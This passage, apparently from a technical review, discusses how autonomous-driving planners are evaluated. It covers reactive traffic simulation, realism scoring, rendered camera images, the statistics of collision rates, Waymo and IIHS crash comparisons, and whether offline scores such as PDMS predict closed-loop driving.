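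There are two reasons for doubt. First, Test14-hard consists of scenarios in which PDM-Closed scored lowest, which puts PDM-Closed and its close relative PDM-Hybrid at a disadvantage. Second, the nuPlan-R scores are very close to those with plain replay. *ExecDiffuser* lists replay scores on Test14-hard of 76.0 for Diffusion Planner and 65.1 for PDM-Closed, within about two points of their nuPlan-R scores. Much of the change may therefore come from moving back towards recorded traffic, which suits planners trained on recordings.

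A second experiment suggests the opposite. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov et al., 2025) used SMART to control the other vehicles in nuPlan. SMART is a network that predicts each vehicle's next half-second of movement much as a language model predicts the next word. Nearly all scores were lower than with IDM traffic. On the hard set, Diffusion Planner dropped from 68 to 63 and PDM-Closed from 76 to 74, so PDM-Closed kept its lead.

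The recorded human drive helps explain the disagreement. On the hard set, it scores 69 with IDM, 86 in nuPlan-R and 64 with SMART. Traffic in nuPlan-R evidently stays close enough to the recording for the human's original path to work, while SMART's traffic departs too far from it.

PDM-Closed, PDM-Hybrid and CaRL all score 93 on Val14 with IDM traffic. When SMART controls the traffic instead, CaRL scores 90 and the other two score 89. Switching from IDM to SMART lowers scores by about five points on average for imitation planners and two for rule-based planners. Hagedorn and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to the fact that IDM vehicles leave large gaps and yield early.

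Some scores rise in multi-lane scenes when SMART vehicles replace IDM traffic, because SMART vehicles respond to cars in the next lane. The IDM planner, for example, gains 12 points when driving through pick-up and drop-off areas. With IDM traffic, the planner and the other vehicles don't respond to each other until they share a lane, which puts the planner at a disadvantage in these scenes. Its overall score is 77 with either kind of traffic.

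An evaluator who tests a planner with only one kind of traffic cannot tell how much the score depends on that choice. New work such as *DriveAnchor* (2026) still relies on IDM for the reactive result.

### Scoring the realism of simulated traffic

Peng et al. and Hagedorn et al. present their traffic as more realistic than IDM. The best-known test of such claims is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. Entrants receive about one second of recorded traffic and simulate the next eight seconds 32 times, with up to 128 road users. Montali et al. reject collision rate as a measure of realism because road users that never move can bring it to zero. They instead measure how likely the simulation was to produce what really happened.

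The realism score uses measures of motion (speed, acceleration and turning), interaction (distance to the nearest object, collisions and time to collision) and position on the road (distance to the edge and leaving the road). For each measure, the evaluator sorts the simulated values into bins and takes the share in the recorded value's bin as that value's likelihood. If 40% of a car's simulated speeds lie between 8 and 9 m/s, a recorded speed of 8.5 m/s has a likelihood of 0.4. The score is a weighted average of these likelihoods. Hagedorn and colleagues report scores of 0.76 for SMART and 0.62 for IDM.

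In Cornelisse, *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, random movement scores 0.45 and 32 perfect copies of the recorded driving score only 0.82, so the scale's useful range is narrower than it looks. The copies score below 1 because a car's speed changes during the recording, which spreads its values over more than one bin.

Cornelisse argues that simulated road users should not always match recorded behaviour as closely as possible. Collisions and leaving the road make up half the score. If the recording contains a collision, the simulated car must also collide to get full marks. In a sample of 5,000 scenes, 4.2% of the recorded paths contained a collision and 16.3% left the road. Almost all the collisions must be labelling errors, since the data show ordinary driving. When Cornelisse copied the human paths exactly but removed these events, the score was 0.72, which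 would have ranked 35th of 36 on the leaderboard.

The score also doesn't depend on how often a car collides within one simulation. One collision in each of the 32 simulations lowers the score from 0.82 to 0.57, but a collision at every time step of a single simulation barely changes it.

Part of this objection depends on what the simulated traffic is for. When it is used to test a planner, it should include drivers who make mistakes, because real drivers do. But the score also rewards copying faulty labels, which has no use. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports a similar conflict. SMART scored higher on realism than vehicles trained mostly by driving against copies of themselves (0.755 against 0.725), although it collided more often.

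Waymo's challenge also doesn't test how simulated traffic responds to a planner that does something unexpected, which is the ability an evaluator needs most. The entrant's model controls the ego vehicle as well as the traffic, so no separate planner is involved. Zhang and colleagues tested this ability by fixing the ego vehicle's path in advance. When SMART controlled every vehicle, other vehicles caused 0.01 collisions with the ego vehicle per scene. When the ego vehicle followed the fixed path, they caused 0.14, compared with 0.98 for replayed traffic.

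How closely a traffic model matched the recording did not predict this ability well. The CTG model had a smaller displacement error than the MTR model (1.9 m against 2.5 m), but its vehicles caused about four times as many collisions with the ego vehicle.

### Rendering what the cameras would see

nuPlan gives the planner boxes, so its simulator can move the ego vehicle anywhere. An end-to-end planner needs camera images from places where the recording car never was, and Caesar and colleagues decided not to alter or synthesise any for nuPlan.

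HUGSIM, WorldEngine and AlpaSim render such images from reconstructions of recorded streets. A common technique, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the street as a very large number of soft, coloured blobs. Software adjusts their position, shape and colour until images rendered from the recorded camera positions match the originals. Moving vehicles are modelled separately from the street, so the simulator can put them elsewhere. The evaluator must still choose how those vehicles behave.

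The images are most reliable near the recorded path. Further away, the view may include surfaces that the original cameras never recorded, such as the far side of a parked van, and the software has to estimate them or leave them smeared. Stray blobs that look like obstacles can appear in the air. Moving cars may leave faint trails, and a car placed in a new position may lack a shadow. Pedestrians, whom NeuroNCAP leaves out, are especially difficult to render.

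Rendering faults can look like bad planning in the results. A planner may brake for a floating smear and seem overcautious, or miss a blurred car and seem unable to detect obstacles. Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 10 m/s towards a stopped car and can brake at 4 m/s², so it needs 12.5 m to stop. If the planner recognises the car at 25 m in real images but only at 12 m in rendered ones, it hits the car at 2 m/s in the simulator but would stop 12.5 m short of it on the road.

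An evaluator can look for such errors by rendering images at the recorded camera positions and giving the planner both the real and the rendered images. The scene is the same, so any consistent difference in its plans comes from the rendering. This check covers only the recorded path, where the rendered images are best. Elsewhere, the evaluator can run an object detector on the rendered images and compare its detections with the vehicles' positions in the simulator. If the detector misses the car that the planner hit, the rendering may be at fault, and the evaluator should inspect the images before attributing the collision to the planner.

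## How many scenarios or miles a collision rate needs

Even with realistic traffic and images, a collision rate depends on which scenes the test happens to contain. A planner that would collide in 2% of all possible scenes will rarely collide in exactly 2% of a sample. This difference is called sampling error, and because collisions are rare, it is often larger than the gap between two planners' collision rates.

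### The margin around a simulated rate

If a planner collides in a share p of n scenarios, an approximate 95% confidence interval for its true rate is

```
p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)
```

The true collision rate is the rate over the whole population of scenes that the sample represents. If an evaluator drew many samples and computed a 95% confidence interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

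Dauner and colleagues report an at-fault collision rate of about 2% for PDM-Hybrid on the 1,118 scenarios of Val14, or about 22 collisions. The 95% confidence interval is 1.2% to 2.8%, a margin of 0.8 percentage points on either side. Halving that margin would take four times as many scenarios.

Telling two planners apart takes even more scenarios. Suppose their true collision rates are 2% and 1.5%, and each drives its own random sample of scenarios. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each planner needs about 10,800 scenarios, nearly ten times the size of Val14.

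### When nothing goes wrong

The formula breaks down for a planner with no collisions, because it gives a margin of zero. The evaluator can instead look for the highest true rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time. If scenarios are independent, the chance of no collision in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ, so

```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3 / n          because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small
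```

If a planner completes n routes or scenarios without a collision, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its true collision rate at about 3/n. For Bench2Drive's 220 routes, that limit is about 1.4%, and for Val14 it is 0.27%. A planner with a true rate of 1% would get through 220 routes without a collision about 11% of the time.

Counting near misses as well gives the evaluator more events from the same scenes.

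### Comparing planners on the same scenes

Benchmarks run every planner through the same scenes, and an evaluator can use this to make a comparison more precise. Suppose planner A collides in 22 of the 1,118 scenarios and planner B in 12:

| | B collides | B does not collide |
|---|---|---|
| A collides | 11 | 11 |
| A does not collide | 1 | 1,095 |

The planners' results differ in only 12 scenes, and B does better in 11 of them. By McNemar's test, a split at least this uneven would occur 0.6% of the time if the planners were equally safe. The 11 scenes in which both collide and the 1,095 in which neither does don't help show which is better. The difference is 0.9 points, with a paired interval of 0.3 to 1.5. If the evaluator instead treats the results as two separate samples, the interval widens to −0.1 to 1.9, so the planners might be equally safe.

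Pairing helps when planners fail in the same scenarios. If A and B had only two collision scenarios in common, the rest would split 20 to 10, and a split that uneven would occur by chance about 10% of the time. In the best case, where the safer planner collides only in scenarios where the other does too, detecting the difference between 2% and 1.5% takes about 1,600 scenarios per planner, compared with 10,800 without pairing.

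These calculations assume that scenes are independent, but scenes cut from one recording share the same weather, streets and traffic. Dauner and colleagues start their scenarios at least 15 seconds apart, which prevents overlap, though the scenarios can still be similar. An evaluator can allow for this similarity by resampling whole recordings. The evaluator draws recordings at random, with repeats allowed, until there are as many as in the original set, then computes the difference between the planners using every scene from the drawn recordings. After thousands of such draws, the middle 95% of these differences form the 95% confidence interval.

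Resampling by recording usually widens the interval. If Val14 came from 140 recordings with eight scenes each, and results within a recording had a correlation of 0.1, its 1,118 scenes would carry as much information as about 660 independent ones. The margin on a 2% rate would grow from 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points. NeuroNCAP is an extreme case of repeated sampling from few recordings. Its 100 runs per scenario measure the planner's reliability in that scenario well, but the scenarios come from only 14 recordings.

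Scores also vary between runs of the same planner on the same routes. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* reports that repeated submissions of an identical planner to the CARLA Leaderboard differed by more than one Driving Score point. That is a large difference, since the best entry in the paper's comparison scored 6.9. In the same comparison, removing about half of TransFuser++'s training data raised its score from 5.2 to 5.6. A gain that small could be due to chance, but the result still suggests that much of the discarded data was redundant.

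Scores also vary between training runs, because a network starts from random numbers set by a seed. Suppose different seeds give scores with a standard deviation of 1 point. If developers train each of two planners once, a gap of less than about 2.8 points could be due to the seeds. With three seeds each, that threshold falls to about 1.6 points. Testing on more scenes does not reduce this variation. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* calls for standard tests with several seeds and uses three for some of its results. On 400 short routes, for example, a change to the training method raised the mean score from 82 to 85, with a spread of at most 1 point between seeds.

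### Hard scenes and ordinary driving

Even a precise collision rate on a benchmark does not measure the rate in ordinary driving. Val14 contains up to 100 scenarios of each of 14 types, a selection that Dauner and colleagues describe as challenging. At 15 seconds each, its 1,118 scenarios total 4.7 hours of driving, so 22 collisions amount to one every 13 minutes. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, gives a rate of about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles for US drivers, which at 25 mph is one crash every 21,000 hours.

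In principle, an evaluator could convert one rate into the other by weighting each scenario type by how often it occurs on the road:

```
road rate = f₁·p₁ + f₂·p₂ + …
```

Here fᵢ is the share of driving that belongs to type i, and pᵢ is the collision rate in that type. But 100 scenarios per type are too few to estimate each pᵢ well. Two collisions in 100 scenarios give a confidence interval from 0.2% to 7%. If uneventful cruising makes up 90% of driving and the planner has no collisions in 100 cruising scenarios, its true collision rate in cruising could still be 3%, and cruising would then account for most of the total rate.

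### How many miles on public roads

Kalra and Paddock asked how far automated vehicles would have to drive to show that they are as safe as people. Their calculation is the rule of three applied to miles. If R is the chance of driving one mile without a failure, the confidence C that n failure-free miles provide is

```
C = 1 − Rⁿ,   so   n = ln(1 − C) / ln R
```

In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. With C = 0.95, the formula gives 275 million miles. The same formula gives much shorter distances for less serious events:

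| Event | US rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

A test fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. A single death during those miles would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20% would require data from about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, which the fleet would take 400 years to drive. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove a vehicle's safety by test-driving it before release.

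At the time, Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles in automated mode. The project became Waymo, whose vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo says this is still too few miles for a statistical comparison of fatal crashes alone. It drove most of these miles while running a taxi service, so it could not have used them to prove safety before the service began.

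### Crash rates of driverless taxis

Waymo regularly compares its crash rate with that of human drivers on surface streets in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It uses the method from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), an earlier study of 56.7 million miles.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) presents an independent comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covering 2021 to 2024. The researchers took the crash reports that companies must file with the US road-safety regulator, removed duplicates, and read each description to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. They kept 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles.

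| Comparison | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues: police-reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% | 60% to 75% |
| Teoh and colleagues: injury crashes | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% | 68% to 89% |
| Waymo: injury crashes | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Waymo: airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
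| Waymo: serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The intervals in the last three rows use the crash counts implied by Waymo's figures and assume that the human rate is exact. The last row is based on about three crashes, whereas human drivers would have had about 58.

Results for single cities can be much less certain. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for both Atlanta and Los Angeles. In Atlanta, it had no serious crashes in only 8.6 million miles, so by the rule of three its true rate could be as high as 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22. In Los Angeles, it had none in 67 million miles, which puts the upper limit at 0.045, well below the human rate of 0.15. Teoh and colleagues found a slightly higher crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers in Austin, but that figure is based on two crashes.

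The reduction also varies by type of crash. These are Waymo's counts of injury crashes, beside the number expected from human drivers over the same distance:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Between vehicles, front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |

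Teoh and colleagues' earlier data showed no clear benefit for cyclists. Waymo had three crashes involving cyclists, a rate 1.19 times the human rate, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69.

These results apply only to Waymo. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026), so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

### Choices that change the comparison

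The definition of a crash can change whether automated vehicles appear safer than human drivers. Until 2025, companies had to report even trivial contacts. Teoh and colleagues' sample contains 372 incidents involving driverless Waymo vehicles on public roads, or 7.4 per million miles. Comparing all of them with police-reported human crashes would make Waymo's rate 83% higher than the human rate, whereas counting only police-reportable incidents makes it 68% lower. Sorting the incidents by severity requires judgement, and the descriptions often lacked detail. Teoh and colleagues counted doubtful cases as reportable, which raises Waymo's rate.

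People also leave many crashes unreported, including about 32% of those with injuries, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Teoh and colleagues do not correct the human figures, and Waymo does not correct the human rates of crashes with airbag deployment or serious injuries, yet these comparisons also show large reductions.

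Another possible mistake is to compare a company's rate of crashed vehicles with a national rate of crashes. The average US crash involves 1.8 vehicles. For 2022, Waymo gives national rates of 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The second figure is the right comparison because a company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes.

The choice of roads matters even more. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and most of the rest probably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues include Oakland and other surrounding areas, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and dense districts have higher crash rates. The reduction in injury crashes is 90% by Waymo's figures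 and 76% by those of Teoh and colleagues. Waymo's weighting seems the fairer match, but it makes the human rate change as the service grows. The overall human injury rate fell from 3.91 in Waymo's March 2026 edition to 3.77 three months later.

Neither comparison adjusts for time of day. Human crash rates are higher late at night, and 41% of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS data happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo drives more at night than people do, adjusting for this would make its record look better, but there is no public data on how many of its miles are driven at night.

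Both comparisons count every crash a vehicle is involved in, whoever caused it. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's vehicle was, or might have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. If human crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average and each crash has one main contributor, Waymo's rate of causing crashes is about 91% below the human rate. That figure is less reliable than the involvement rate because it depends on the companies' own descriptions.

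Waymo's totals also combine many versions of its software. Between the March and June 2026 editions, its vehicles drove another 50.7 million miles and had about 27 injury crashes, compared with about 36 expected at the earlier rate. The software may have improved, but chance could easily produce that gap. Even 50 million miles are too few to show a moderate change in the injury rate from one quarter to the next.

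A crash rate on the road also depends on much more than the planner, including the sensors, the brakes, the streets the company chooses to serve and the staff who advise vehicles remotely in difficult situations. Injury rates also depend on how many people are in the vehicle. Of the 64 Waymo vehicles in the IIHS data, 31 were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. Empty vehicles are therefore unlikely to explain most of the reduction in injury crashes.

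### Evidence of excessive caution

Simulated scores can reward a planner for stopping unnecessarily. On real roads, a car using such a planner would probably be rear-ended more often.

Among the two-vehicle crashes in the IIHS data, a Waymo vehicle hit the vehicle ahead in 2 and was hit from behind in 13. This imbalance could result from abrupt braking or from Waymo vehicles rarely hitting others, so rates per mile are more informative. Per mile, Waymo vehicles ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into Waymo vehicles 40% less often than into human-driven ones, with an interval from 65% less to 3% more. These data therefore provide no evidence that Waymo's driving style makes other drivers more likely to hit its vehicles from behind.

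Waymo's newer figures are less favourable. Front-to-rear crashes have by far the smallest reduction of the crash types in the table, and they make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 17% of those expected from human drivers. Waymo's page does not show which vehicle hit the other. If the split is the same as in the IIHS data, other drivers hit a Waymo from behind in about 76 of its 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, and human drivers would have been hit from behind in about 85 of their expected 169. By this rough estimate, Waymo has almost no advantage in injury crashes where it is hit from behind. Without the correction for unreported human crashes, its rate of these crashes would be about a third higher than the human rate.

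A rear-end crash does not show whether the vehicle in front had a good reason to stop. In 28 of the 64 IIHS crashes, the Waymo was stationary, but it may have been waiting at a red light or picking up a passenger. There is some direct evidence of poor stopping. Teoh and colleagues examined 53 front-to-rear crashes involving automated vehicles from several companies and considered the automated vehicle a definite or possible main contributor in seven. It hit the vehicle ahead in only three crashes, so in at least four of the seven it may have contributed in some other way, perhaps by braking or stopping unexpectedly.

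Waymo says its comparison includes crashes in which someone hits a Waymo that has stopped in the road. The comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo, because police data do not count untouched vehicles. So if a Waymo stops without reason and the two cars behind it collide with each other, the crash does not raise Waymo's crash rate.

Hawkins (2026), a transport journalist, reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. Crash rates leave out stops that only delay people. In 2023, for example, the San Francisco fire department complained that driverless taxis were obstructing its crews. Without a count of such stops per mile for both Waymo and human drivers, nobody can say whether Waymo causes more.

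## Checking whether an offline score predicts closed-loop driving

Road miles accumulate too slowly to guide everyday development, and a closed-loop test in CARLA takes hours per planner. Developers therefore make many choices using offline (open-loop) scores such as displacement error and PDMS. To check whether such a score predicts closed-loop driving, researchers run a set of planners through both kinds of test and compare the results.

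### Why the two can disagree

Suppose three planners each add a sideways error of 0.1 m every half second. In open loop, every plan starts from the human driver's position, so the error after half a second is always 0.1 m. In closed loop, each plan starts where the last one left the vehicle. Planner A corrects half of the existing offset each time, planner B corrects none of it, and planner C increases it by 20% because its training data contain no vehicles away from the centre of the lane.

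| Planner | Open-loop error at 0.5 s | Closed-loop offset after 4 s | Closed-loop offset after 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 m | 0.2 m | 0.2 m |
| B | 0.1 m | 0.8 m | 1.6 m |
| C | 0.1 m | 1.6 m | 8.7 m |

A car 2 m wide in a 3.5 m lane has 0.75 m to spare on each side, so B and C leave the lane within four seconds. The open-loop error cannot distinguish the three planners because it does not measure how they recover from positions absent from the recorded human driving.

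Open-loop and closed-loop scores can also differ because a scene allows several good plans and the recording contains only one. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten et al., 2023) shows a scene in which the rule-based IDM planner chooses a different lane from the human driver. IDM gets a low open-loop score for this, but a high closed-loop score because it stays on the road throughout. PDM-Open predicts the human's lane and scores well in open loop. In closed loop, it begins to extrapolate its own errors after half a second and eventually drives off the road.

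Guan and colleagues add that closed-loop results depend on the controller and the simulator, which an open-loop test leaves out.

### Early evidence from nuPlan

UrbanDriver and IDM, whose order reverses between open and closed loop, were two of the four baseline planners that Karnchanachari and colleagues tested on nuPlan:

| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|
| UrbanDriver (learned) | 0.90 | 0.68 |
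| Raster planner (learned) | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| IDM (rule-based) | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | 0.22 | 0.32 |

IDM also ranks below the raster planner offline but above it in closed loop. Karnchanachari and colleagues attribute both reversals to situations missing from the learned planners' training data. Both scores rank the constant-speed planner last, but they disagree about which planner is best.

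Researchers usually measure such agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. If d is the difference between a planner's ranks in the two tests and n is the number of planners, then without ties

```
ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n·(n² − 1))
```

A rank correlation of 1 means both tests rank the planners in the same order, −1 means they rank them in opposite orders, and a value near 0 means one ranking doesn't help predict the other.

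Dauner and colleagues found a negative correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores on the Val14 scenarios. Across the six planners in their main comparison, excluding their hybrid planner, ρ was −0.89. They also modified individual planners. For example, cutting IDM's acceleration setting from 1.0 to 0.1 m/s² raised its open-loop score from 38 to 48 but lowered its closed-loop score from 76 to 66.

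Their planner, PDM-Hybrid, won the 2023 nuPlan competition by treating the open-loop and closed-loop tests as separate tasks. It keeps the first two seconds of PDM-Closed's plan and applies a learned correction to the rest. nuPlan's controller uses only those first two seconds, so the correction hardly affects the driving. PDM-Closed and PDM-Hybrid both scored 93 in closed loop, but the correction doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84.

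### Correlation tests for PDMS and EPDMS

PDMS should predict closed-loop results better than distance from the human's path does. Dauner and colleagues tested this for NAVSIM by comparing both measures with nuPlan's closed-loop score over 15 seconds with replayed traffic. They used 37 rule-based and 114 learned planners on 396 scenarios. The learned planners were variants of only two networks, with different inputs, sizes and amounts of training data.

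Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues report in *Non-Reactive Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* that PDMS had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the closed-loop score, compared with 0.09 for nuPlan's open-loop score. The linear correlations, which measure how closely the points follow a straight line, were 0.49 and 0.06. Squaring 0.49 gives the share of the variation in closed-loop score that a straight-line fit to PDMS explains, about 24%.

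The agreement improved when the closed-loop test was shortened to four seconds, when planners replanned twice a second instead of ten times, or when PDMS scored longer plans. This fits the explanation that errors compound, because errors have less opportunity to grow in a shorter test with fewer new plans. Switching to reactive traffic made little difference.

Cao and colleagues compared the two-stage EPDMS with nuPlan's eight-second closed-loop score on 37 rule-based and 46 learned planners. The linear correlation was 0.89 with both stages and 0.83 with the first alone, so adding the second stage raised the share of variance explained from about 70% to 80%. The two-stage test requires about 13 plans per scene, compared with 80 in an eight-second simulation. With a quarter of the second-stage starting points, the correlation was still above 0.85.

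The single-stage correlation of 0.83 is far above the 0.49 in NAVSIM's earlier test. The second stage cannot explain that difference, so it must come from the shorter closed-loop test, the choice of planners and scenes, or changes to the score. A correlation from one such study is therefore weak evidence of how well the same score would predict a different target.

Some of the agreement also arises because EPDMS and nuPlan's closed-loop score share most of their formula, and both tests use the same type of vehicle model. Cao and colleagues chose the weighting of the second-stage points partly by comparing correlations, which probably makes the final figure slightly optimistic.

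All the planners in this comparison received the true positions of other road users, so the comparison did not test the rendered camera images. Cao and colleagues tested the images separately with LTF, a camera-based planner. Its EPDMS was 62.3 with real images and 61.0 with images rendered from the same positions, but 44.2 from the second-stage starting points. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the unfamiliar positions rather than from poor rendering. Cao and colleagues do not claim that EPDMS predicts driving on real roads.

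### Comparing NAVSIM with Bench2Drive

Wang and colleagues set a harder test by comparing planners' published scores on two unrelated benchmarks. Each planner had run on both NAVSIM, which uses recorded streets, and Bench2Drive, which uses synthetic ones.

They first compared displacement error with Driving Score for seven planners and reported a ρ of −0.36, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.43). A good predictor would have a ρ close to −1, since a low error should go with a high score. However, the seven pairs of figures in their table give a ρ of −0.14. Without TCP, which has by far the largest error and the lowest Driving Score, ρ is +0.37. The data show no reliable relationship, but with seven planners, only a very strong one, with a ρ beyond about ±0.79, would be statistically significant.

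For PDMS, they found complete data on eight planners:

| Planner | PDMS | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | TTC | Progress | Driving Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 95.5 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 95.0 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 97.2 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
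| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 97.7 | 94.6 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 96.8 | 94.9 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 96.0 | 94.6 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 91.9 | 92.9 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| **ρ with Driving Score** | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.83 | – |

SafeDrive ranks two places lower by Driving Score than by PDMS, and four other planners move by one place. The squared rank differences add up to 8, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 48/504 = 0.90. Progress is the best single predictor, and avoiding at-fault collisions is the worst.

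Wang and colleagues then tried a simpler formula that multiplies the averages for collisions, drivable area and progress. It also gave a ρ of 0.90, as did multiplying only drivable area and progress. They conclude that TTC and comfort currently add little information about the ranking because the planners differ little on them.

### The SafeDrive case

*SafeDrive* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) has the best result on every safety sub-score but only the fifth-best Driving Score. The planner estimates the risk of contact with each nearby road user at each moment of a candidate plan. On NAVSIM, it had only 61 collisions in 12,146 scenes.

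Wang and colleagues attribute its lower closed-loop rank to excessive caution. A planner that drives slightly too slowly loses perhaps 2% in a four-second test. On a full route, it might miss a green light, wait through the red and eventually run out of time. They call this the snowball effect. In reactive traffic, a vehicle that avoids every small gap may also get stuck.

The figures do not support this explanation well, although it is plausible. SafeDrive has the third-highest progress score of the eight, and it beats VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt on progress and all three safety sub-scores, yet both have higher Driving Scores. Any formula that rewards higher sub-scores must rank SafeDrive above them, so caution cannot explain its lower Driving Score unless SafeDrive is cautious only in closed loop.

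The explanation also relies partly on penalties for slow driving. Wang and colleagues took the eight Driving Scores from Bench2Drive's protocol, which leaves out the speed penalty. Kim and colleagues list such a penalty when they describe the metric, so it may have applied in their run. Without the penalty, a slow vehicle can still lose points by running out of time or getting blocked, but Bench2Drive's routes are so short that small delays can't add up to much.

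Another possible explanation is that Kim and colleagues tested a different version of SafeDrive on each benchmark, and the Bench2Drive version was a weaker planner. On NAVSIM, SafeDrive used three cameras, low-resolution images and a four-second plan. On Bench2Drive, it used four cameras, higher-resolution images and a three-second plan, and it was trained on different data. Its speed relative to traffic and the reasons it failed routes on Bench2Drive would help to distinguish a weaker planner from an overly cautious one, since excessive caution should produce timeouts rather than collisions. But Kim and colleagues' results table gives only its Driving Score and success rate.

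### How much eight planners can show

With eight planners, a ρ of 0.90 has an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.5 to 0.98. The interval is 0.3 to 0.97 for progress and −0.4 to 0.9 for collisions. These intervals overlap too much to tell which sub-score predicts better.

The order of the correlations also depends on including SafeDrive. Without it, the correlation is 0.93 for drivable area, 0.89 for progress and about 0.67 for collisions. The progress column partly reflects the share of plans that pass the gates. UniAD has nearly the lowest progress score, but its plans that passed both gates made 86% to 88% of the possible progress, slightly more than SafeDrive's 85%. Some of the correlation between progress and Driving Score therefore comes from staying on the road.

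The correlation for collisions is low partly because most of the planners score close to the maximum. Six of the eight have collision sub-scores between 98.1 and 98.6, a difference of about 60 scenes out of 12,146, while their Driving Scores range from 60 to 89. When Dauner and colleagues trained TransFuser three times with different random seeds, its collision sub-score varied from 97.7 to 98.0, so a gap of a few tenths between two planners may be due to chance.

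Newer planners also score near the ceiling. In *Driving on Registers* (2026), adding more simulated training data raised the PDMS of the planner DrivoR from 94.0 to 94.6, close to the human drivers' 94.8. Most of the gain came from progress. The collision sub-score stayed at 99.1, and a sub-score that hardly varies can't be used to rank planners.

PDMS also separates weak planners from strong ones more reliably than it ranks the strong ones. ρ falls to 0.60 among the five planners with the highest PDMS. Driving Scores also vary between runs of the same planner, by about five points according to Wang and colleagues, which is more than the gap between VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt.

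The tests of displacement error and PDMS are not fully comparable, because the first used Driving Scores with speed penalties, the second used scores without them, and the sets of planners differed. For the three planners in both tests (UniAD, Hydra-MDP and Hydra-NeXt), PDMS gives the same ranking as Driving Score, while displacement error gives the reverse. This result favours PDMS, but three planners are too few to show much.

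Finally, the eight planners differ in network size, sensors and training data. Newer planners tend to have larger networks and better training methods, which could raise both PDMS and the closed-loop score even if PDMS measured nothing specific to closed-loop driving.

A controlled replication would train several types of planner with the same sensors, data and plan length, using several random seeds for each. The training data should all come from one expert program. Koran and colleagues note that this is not true of published Bench2Drive planners. The evaluator would compute the offline score and run the closed-loop test in the same simulator, so that differences in scenery could not affect the comparison. To test the caution explanation, the evaluator could run each trained network at several speed settings and record whether each failure is a collision or a timeout. With 30 independent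 planners, the interval around a correlation of 0.90 would shrink to about 0.8 to 0.95.

Without such a study, a high PDMS justifies running a closed-loop test but does not replace it. Guan and colleagues likewise recommend using at least one score from real recordings and one reactive closed-loop test.

### Larger versions of the same model

The evidence is more encouraging when developers compare versions of one model. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a series of Waymo models with increasing amounts of computing, using data from 447,000 hours of human driving. The models learned to predict how road users move, and their prediction error, measured as open-loop loss, fell steadily as computing increased.

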